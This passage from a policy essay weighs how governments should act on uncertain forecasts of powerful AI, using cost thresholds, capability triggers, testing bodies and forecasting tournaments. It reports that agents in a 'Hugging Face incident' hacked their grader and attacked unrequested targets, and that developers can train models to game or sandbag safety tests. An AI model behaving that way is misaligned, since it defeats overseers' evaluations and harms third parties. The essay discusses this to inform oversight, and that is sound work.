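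The account of who benefits is convincing, but the institute exaggerated in places. It wrote that AI firms constantly claim AGI is "months or weeks away", citing an Altman essay and a Microsoft paper, neither of which gives such a date. It described the Pentagon's Strategic Computing programme as universally acknowledged to be a failure, although its record was mixed. It also relied on scholars who held that AI can only remix what people have already made, a view that looks weak now that AI is proving new theorems. The institute has its own interest in moving attention to present-day harms, but that is no better a reason to dismiss it than Anthropic's share price is to dismiss Amodei.

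### When the speaker does have a motive

Amodei answers such critics by saying that people have accused Anthropic of hype for a long time, but a company can exaggerate for years, so the age of the accusation doesn't prove it wrong. In his November essay he also traced his work on the risks of AI back to 2016, before Anthropic existed, and said that the company had often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for its mission. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which he wrote with colleagues in 2016, is about accidents in machine learning systems, so he was worried long before he owned shares in Anthropic. However, the paper contains no forecast of when AI would become dangerous, and his sincerity about the risk doesn't make his dates more accurate.

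A speaker's motive can lower the likelihood ratio to 1, but it doesn't make a forecast false. For the ratio to fall below 1, the speaker would have to be more likely to announce a danger when there is none than when there is one. This is rare, but it can happen if a company in real trouble keeps quiet to protect its share price. A sudden silence from a company that used to warn loudly would therefore be worth investigating.

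The British politician Darren Jones tried to avoid the question of motive. In a letter to Burnham and the UN secretary-general, he wrote that some people feared the end of humanity while others saw "marketing hype" ahead of share sales, and concluded, "Either way, governments must now step in." But sound fears would be a reason for the treaty on superintelligence that Jones wants, while hype would call for action by financial regulators.

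## Choose measures when the date is uncertain

An official who has checked a forecast and considered who made it may still be unsure whether powerful AI has a 10 percent or a 60 percent chance of arriving within two years. How much this uncertainty matters depends on which measures the government is considering.

Suppose a measure costs 1 and would avoid a loss of 20 if powerful AI arrived within two years. (The units could be billions of dollars.) If the probability of arrival is *p*, the expected benefit is 20*p*, so the measure is worth taking when *p* is above 5 percent. In general, a measure with cost *C* that avoids a loss *L* is worth taking when

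*p* > *C* / *L*

A measure that costs 10 and avoids the same loss is worth taking only if the probability is above 50 percent. The table shows the expected gain for two officials who disagree about the date.

| Official's probability | Measure costing 1 | Measure costing 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 2 − 1 = +1 | 2 − 10 = −8 |
| 60 percent | 12 − 1 = +11 | 12 − 10 = +2 |

Both officials should take the cheap measure, and they don't need to settle the date first. They disagree about the expensive measure, so a careful check of the forecast is worth the effort for that decision.

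A real measure may have a benefit *B* even if powerful AI never arrives, cause some harm *H*, and avoid only a fraction *e* of the loss. The threshold is then (*C* + *H* − *B*) / (*e* × *L*). If hospitals spend 1 on backup systems that save 0.8 by limiting the damage from ordinary cyberattacks, the threshold falls from 5 percent (1 / 20) to 1 percent (0.2 / 20).

### Sorting the main proposals

Testing models before release is cheap compared with defence spending. A draft bill in Congress would authorise $100 million for the federal testing centre. In his September essay, Amodei estimated that a swarm of AI agents controlling the internet could do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If the damage were $200 billion, the centre would repay its budget if it lowered the chance of such an attack by one in 2,000 each year. Testing also causes delays for developers, but an official could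 reject Amodei's timeline and still find testing worthwhile.

Securing model weights is also worthwhile whenever powerful AI arrives, because the models companies already have are worth stealing. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. Amodei proposed in June that the law should require better security, along with regular attempts by friendly hackers to break in.

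The value of export controls depends much more on when powerful AI arrives. Controls can hold a rival back for a few years, but they also give it a reason to build its own chip industry. If powerful AI arrives during the delay, the controls may matter a great deal. If it arrives fifteen years later, the rival may already make its own advanced chips. Amodei listed chip controls among policies that "preserve optionality", but they do so only if they don't push the rival to make its own chips.

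A crash programme to build AGI, like the one a congressional commission proposed in 2024, costs the most and can provoke a rival. Suppose it costs 10 and raises the chance of a confrontation by 15 percentage points, and the confrontation would also do 20 in harm. This adds an expected harm of 3, which raises the threshold from 50 to 65 percent (13 / 20), so even the official who says 60 percent should refuse. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) describes a forum at the US Capitol where panellists were repeatedly sceptical of a traditional "Manhattan Project for AI".

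Whether rivals join a pause can matter more than the date. If one country pauses at a cost of 10 and avoids only half of a loss of 20, the threshold is 100 percent (10 / (0.5 × 20)), so no forecast could justify the pause. In his November essay, Amodei called a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

Campaigners for a pause answer that the loss is far greater than 20, because it could include everyone's life. If it is 1,000, even the half-effective pause is justified by a 2 percent chance, so small changes in the forecast no longer matter. This is a fair use of the formula, but someone who also puts the loss from losing the race to China at 1,000 can justify a crash programme in the same way. When losses are this large, almost every measure passes, including measures that work against each other, so officials have to compare how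 much each one reduces the risk.

| Measure | Cost | Value if powerful AI comes late | Main cost of its own | Does the date decide? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Low | Finds dangers in current models | Delay, and false reassurance | No |
| Securing model weights | Low to moderate | Protects current models | Slower work inside companies | No |
| Export controls | Moderate | May be negative | Lost sales, and a rival's own chip industry | Largely |
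| Crash programme | Very high | Little that companies wouldn't build anyway | Provokes rivals | Yes, and even a near date may not be enough |
| Pause | Very high | Mostly the cost of delayed benefits | Rivals may catch up | Less than the size of the loss and whether rivals join |

The about 80 people at the Capitol forum in September 2025 broadly agreed on "no-regrets" actions, which help whether or not anyone can predict the date. They suggested war games about AI incidents, independent testing, and a coordination office modelled partly on the National Counterterrorism Center. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, paid for the event. "No-regrets" is a little too generous, since a coordination office takes staff from other work, so "low-threshold" is a better description.

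### Commitments tied to capabilities

A government can commit to adopting an expensive measure if tests show that AI has gained a particular ability, rather than adopting it now or doing nothing. The Capitol forum's participants wanted to watch for such abilities, such as automating research or working alone for long periods, because they doubted both predicted dates for AGI and academic benchmarks.

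Suppose the measure costing 10 still works if the government waits for a warning. A testing programme costs 0.2. If powerful AI is coming within two years, the tests give a timely warning 80 percent of the time, and if it isn't, they give a false alarm 5 percent of the time. For the official who puts the chance of powerful AI within two years at 60 percent, the gain is 0.6 × 0.8 × 10 from timely warnings, minus 0.4 × 0.05 × 10 for false alarms and 0.2 for the tests, which comes to 4.4. The last column shows the results if the tests give a timely warning only 20 percent of the time.

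| Official's probability | Do nothing | Spend 10 now | Wait for a good trigger | Wait for a trigger that is usually late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 0 | −8 | +0.15 | −0.45 |
| 60 percent | 0 | +2 | +4.4 | +0.8 |

The two officials can agree on a policy if it has a good trigger, even though they still disagree about the date. If the trigger comes late, they disagree about the policy too, because one should do nothing and the other should spend the money now.

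A trigger needs a named ability, a test with a pass mark, someone independent to run it, an action that follows and a deadline for that action. It should also specify who can waive it. One for cyberattacks might read:

> If the national testing body finds that a model, with its safeguards removed, can break into at least 3 of 10 test copies of a power-grid control system without human help, the developer may not release it until the body confirms that the safeguards block such attacks. The body must report within 30 days of receiving the model. Only the energy minister may waive this rule, and the minister must give Parliament written reasons within a week.

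Such tests should use models with their safeguards removed, because a thief or a determined user might get around those safeguards. American testers may already receive models in this form, according to JBizNews' *Tech Giants Open AI Models to Government Vetting Before Public Launch*.

#### Tests that models or developers can game

Developers can train a model to do well on a known safety test, or to score just below a known threshold. AI agents can also cheat. Amodei wrote that the agents in the Hugging Face incident tried to hack the program grading them. The US testing centre has published research on agents that cheat in evaluations. Testers can respond by keeping some tasks secret, changing them often and checking records of what the model did as well as its score.

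Secrecy about the rules is harder to defend. In August the White House finished the voluntary testing framework that followed Trump's June order. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reported that only a select group of companies would know the details. The framework was still unpublished in September, according to *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (CBS News, 2026). *The White House AI Framework Is Voluntary* (Goryachev, 2026) reported that the threshold was classified. A secret threshold is harder to game, but outsiders can't tell whether a model has crossed it or whether officials have moved it.

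#### Tests that models pass too late

A trigger must go off well before the danger arrives, since testing and responding both take time. Suppose a government tests models every six months and needs another six to act. METR's measure of the length of tasks AI can complete has been doubling about every 3.6 months. At that pace, task length could grow about tenfold in the year between the last reassuring test and the response (2^(12/3.6)), so the trigger should be set at a tenth of the dangerous level. If the doubling time is seven months, about a third is enough. People who disagree about dates can therefore also disagree about how early to set the trigger.

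Tests before release can also miss dangers from a company's own use of a model. A developer may use a new model to build its successor months before selling either one. Amodei's June proposal lists automated research among four risks to test for, but blocking a release doesn't stop a company from using the model itself. His later proposals for resident evaluators and limits on recursive self-improvement address internal use more directly.

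### How a government can form its own view

Officials who rely on companies for both forecasts and test results can't check either. The America First Policy Institute's *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government* argues that a small team of analysts could have predicted AI's rising energy demand years ahead, but that the government lacked the staff and the mandate. The institute supports Trump's AI policy, so support for independent expertise isn't limited to people who want stricter rules.

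#### National testing bodies

This autumn the administration renamed the US testing centre, previously the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, a web page from its parent agency, NIST, sets out its mandate. The centre tests for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and chemical weapons under voluntary agreements with developers. Its staff therefore work directly with evidence, but nobody there has the job of forecasting when a new risk will appear. The centre must also oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology, which is in tension with testing that technology impartially.

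CAISI receives $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the budget of Britain's AI Security Institute, according to the Associated Press story *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* puts this year's funding at $15 million, including part of a loan, and reports that the British institute has more than three times as many staff. The centre has strong technical staff, including Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, but neither companies nor other federal agencies have to act on its findings.

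The administration showed this in 2026, when it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, but Transformer found that the test results had little influence on the decision, which came from a struggle among officials and business leaders close to the president. In April the White House removed the centre's new director, the former Anthropic researcher Collin Burns, after four days in the job. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reported that officials told the centre in June to stop publishing its model reviews while they carried out Trump's order.

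In October the administration planned to have three of the centre's senior officials report to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Supporters think it could bring the centre more influence and money, while critics fear the White House could alter or soften its findings. Publishing the results again would partly answer the critics, because outsiders could see whether the findings had changed.

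The British institute has no regulatory powers either, but it has more influence. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. In the safety documents for their models, OpenAI and Anthropic credit the institute with finding several vulnerabilities and CAISI with none. The institute still depends on companies' goodwill for early access to models, so a legal right to test them would help it more than a larger budget.

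#### Evaluators inside companies

Amodei's resident evaluators would examine how a company trains its models as well as the finished products, so they could find a dangerous ability before any outside testing body received the model. By November, Anthropic had begun working with some resident evaluators.

Amodei compared the evaluators with bank supervisors, but a bank supervisor works for the state, and a bank can't choose a friendlier one. Wheeler (2026) pointed out in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* that the September accord leaves AI companies free to define the scope of their own oversight. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the mortgage securities the banks had created, and many top-rated securities failed. A government could avoid this conflict by choosing the evaluators, paying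 them from a levy on all large developers and receiving their reports directly.

The draft bill that would give the centre $100 million would do part of this. It would have the government license independent organisations to audit AI models and require leading developers to hire one, but the developers would not have to follow the auditor's recommendations.

#### Scored forecasting among officials

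A government can also find out which of its own people forecast well. From 2011 to 2015 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American spy agencies, ran a forecasting tournament with about 500 questions on world events. University teams recruited volunteers to estimate the probability of events, such as a country testing a nuclear weapon by a given date. The volunteers could update their estimates as news came in. IARPA compared each team's Brier score with the score for the simple average of a control group's forecasts.

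The Good Judgment Project, led by Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers of the University of Pennsylvania, won, beating the control group by 60 percent in the first year and 78 percent in the second, and rival universities by 30 to 70 percent, according to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*. The project randomly assigned volunteers to different conditions to measure what helped. A short tutorial on probability and common biases improved accuracy by about a tenth, and teams of ordinary forecasters beat the crowd by about the same amount. The project trained people, put them in teams and tracked their scores before combining their forecasts statistically, as Popular Science's *How a US intelligence program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’* explains.

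In the second year, the researchers put the best 2 percent of forecasters into five teams of 12. The simple median of those 60 people's forecasts was almost as good as the project's best algorithm, which also used data from 1,200 others, according to Good Judgment's *Superforecasters smashed all accuracy records in their first-ever competition*. Good Judgment grew out of the project and now sells forecasts, so it benefits from this result, but IARPA scored the tournament. A ministry could get much of the benefit with a few dozen good forecasters and a spreadsheet.

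The most famous result comes from a prediction market that IARPA ran for intelligence analysts, who answered the same questions with access to classified material. Luckbox's *The Superforecasters* reports that the superforecasters did 30 percent better than the analysts. But they also beat Good Judgment's market of outside volunteers by about the same margin. The analysts were therefore roughly as good as the volunteers, and the classified material seems to have added little on these questions. An AI company's unpublished test results may help forecasters more.

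The British government built a similar system for its own staff. Cosmic Bazaar, run by the office of the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, began in 2020. A year later it had about 1,300 forecasters, but only around 200 took part regularly. By February 2023 it had 2,000, according to INFER (2023), an American forecasting programme that agreed to ask its own participants the same science and technology questions, which covered AI, biofuels and the future of the internet. INFER ranked its forecasters by how their Brier scores compared with others', but even the leaders had answered at most six questions, too few to tell skill from luck. In August 2024 the Cabinet Office (2024) was looking for a supplier of crowd-forecasting software, which suggests that officials found the exercise useful but is not evidence that its forecasts were accurate.

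Most questions in these tournaments were about events within a year or so. Superforecasters have also badly underestimated AI progress, including on the Olympiad gold medal. An official forecasting group should therefore include AI specialists and get most of its practice on AI questions.

AI systems are now another source of forecasts. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system whose accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters on ForecastBench, a standard test. A ministry could run such a system every day at little cost. But if the system is built on a model from one of the companies making the claims, its forecasts may reflect that company's optimism, so officials should compare forecasts from models with different developers.

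### What to ask every witness

A committee could send the same one-page form to anyone who plans to give a date for powerful AI, or to say that it is far off. The US House already requires witnesses from outside government to disclose related federal grants and contracts, so the idea isn't much of a departure. The form could ask for:

1. the probability that a defined event will happen within two, five and ten years
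2. three events the witness expects in the next 12 months if the forecast is on course, with a probability for each
3. the witness's earlier public forecasts on the subject and how they turned out
4. what the witness and any employer would gain or lose if the government believed the forecast
5. any different date or wording that the employer has given to investors or to another government
6. the measures the witness would still support if the event came ten years later than predicted

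The clerk would publish the answers before the hearing and score the one-year forecasts when they came due. Twenty witnesses would produce 60 such forecasts a year, which is too few to rank individuals but enough to start comparing groups, such as company staff and academics. A witness could refuse to give a probability, and the committee would publish the refusal.

The sixth question is the most useful for drafting a law. If a chief executive says that testing and security would still be worthwhile in 2040 but export controls would not, the committee knows which parts of the request depend on the date.

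### Whether to wait for proof

In his June essay, Amodei argued that institutions move too slowly for governments to wait. Congress can take several years to act, and in that time AI could go from "an amusing toy" to powerful AI. He thought even the early actions governments were taking in 2026 were at least a year behind the technology.

He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the risks would take, so detailed laws might have created pointless paperwork and missed the real dangers. Anthropic therefore supported laws that required companies to disclose their safety procedures and tests. He asked for binding rules only after Claude Mythos Preview had shown what AI could do in cyberattacks. Even then he wanted to keep tougher measures in reserve, and wrote that "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves". In practice, his approach makes stricter rules depend on what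 AI has been shown to do rather than on a forecast, although Anthropic both proposed the rules and built the model that prompted the proposal.

Others think that planning around imminent AGI distracts from existing problems. Grossman (2026), in *The Plausible Techno-Dystopian Future*, argues that AI is causing widespread and growing harm, none of which involves a "digital demon" that kills everyone. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them*, written after the 2025 Paris AI summit, recommends that policymakers spend most of their limited time on more urgent risks, but says they must also understand existential risks.

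The most developed alternative comes from two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They expect AI to be transformative, like electricity and the internet, and reject the view of it as a separate, superintelligent species. They favour resilience, meaning defences that limit damage whatever its source, over restricting powerful AI to a few companies. They argue that such restrictions create single points of failure and would make things worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

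The Hugging Face incident complicates this view, because the agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Still, stronger cyber-defences help against rogue agents as well as human hackers. Resilience also passes the cost test easily, since it is useful under nearly every forecast. It does less against dangers that spread faster than anyone can respond, such as an engineered virus, where stopping the first misuse matters most.

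The claim that attention to AGI crowds out attention to present harms is partly about limited staff and committee time. It is strongest against measures that help only if powerful AI comes soon, such as a crash programme, and weakest against incident reporting or independent audits, which can also expose a biased hiring system or a faulty medical one. Lawfare's *AI Regulation’s Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside* argues that while the two camps fight each other, companies and investors who oppose any regulation play down both present and future harms.

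Whether waiting is safe also depends on how long a measure takes to put in place. A president can sign an emergency order within weeks of an alarming test result. Hiring a hundred skilled testers, hardening data centres against foreign spies or agreeing on inspections with China could take years, so a government that waits for proof may get these measures too late. It makes sense to start the slow work early, even on a modest probability, and to hold off on expensive but quick measures until a trigger is met. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that Congress may do nothing for a while and then rush to strengthen CAISI after "some scary thing happens". A committee could write the bill before then.
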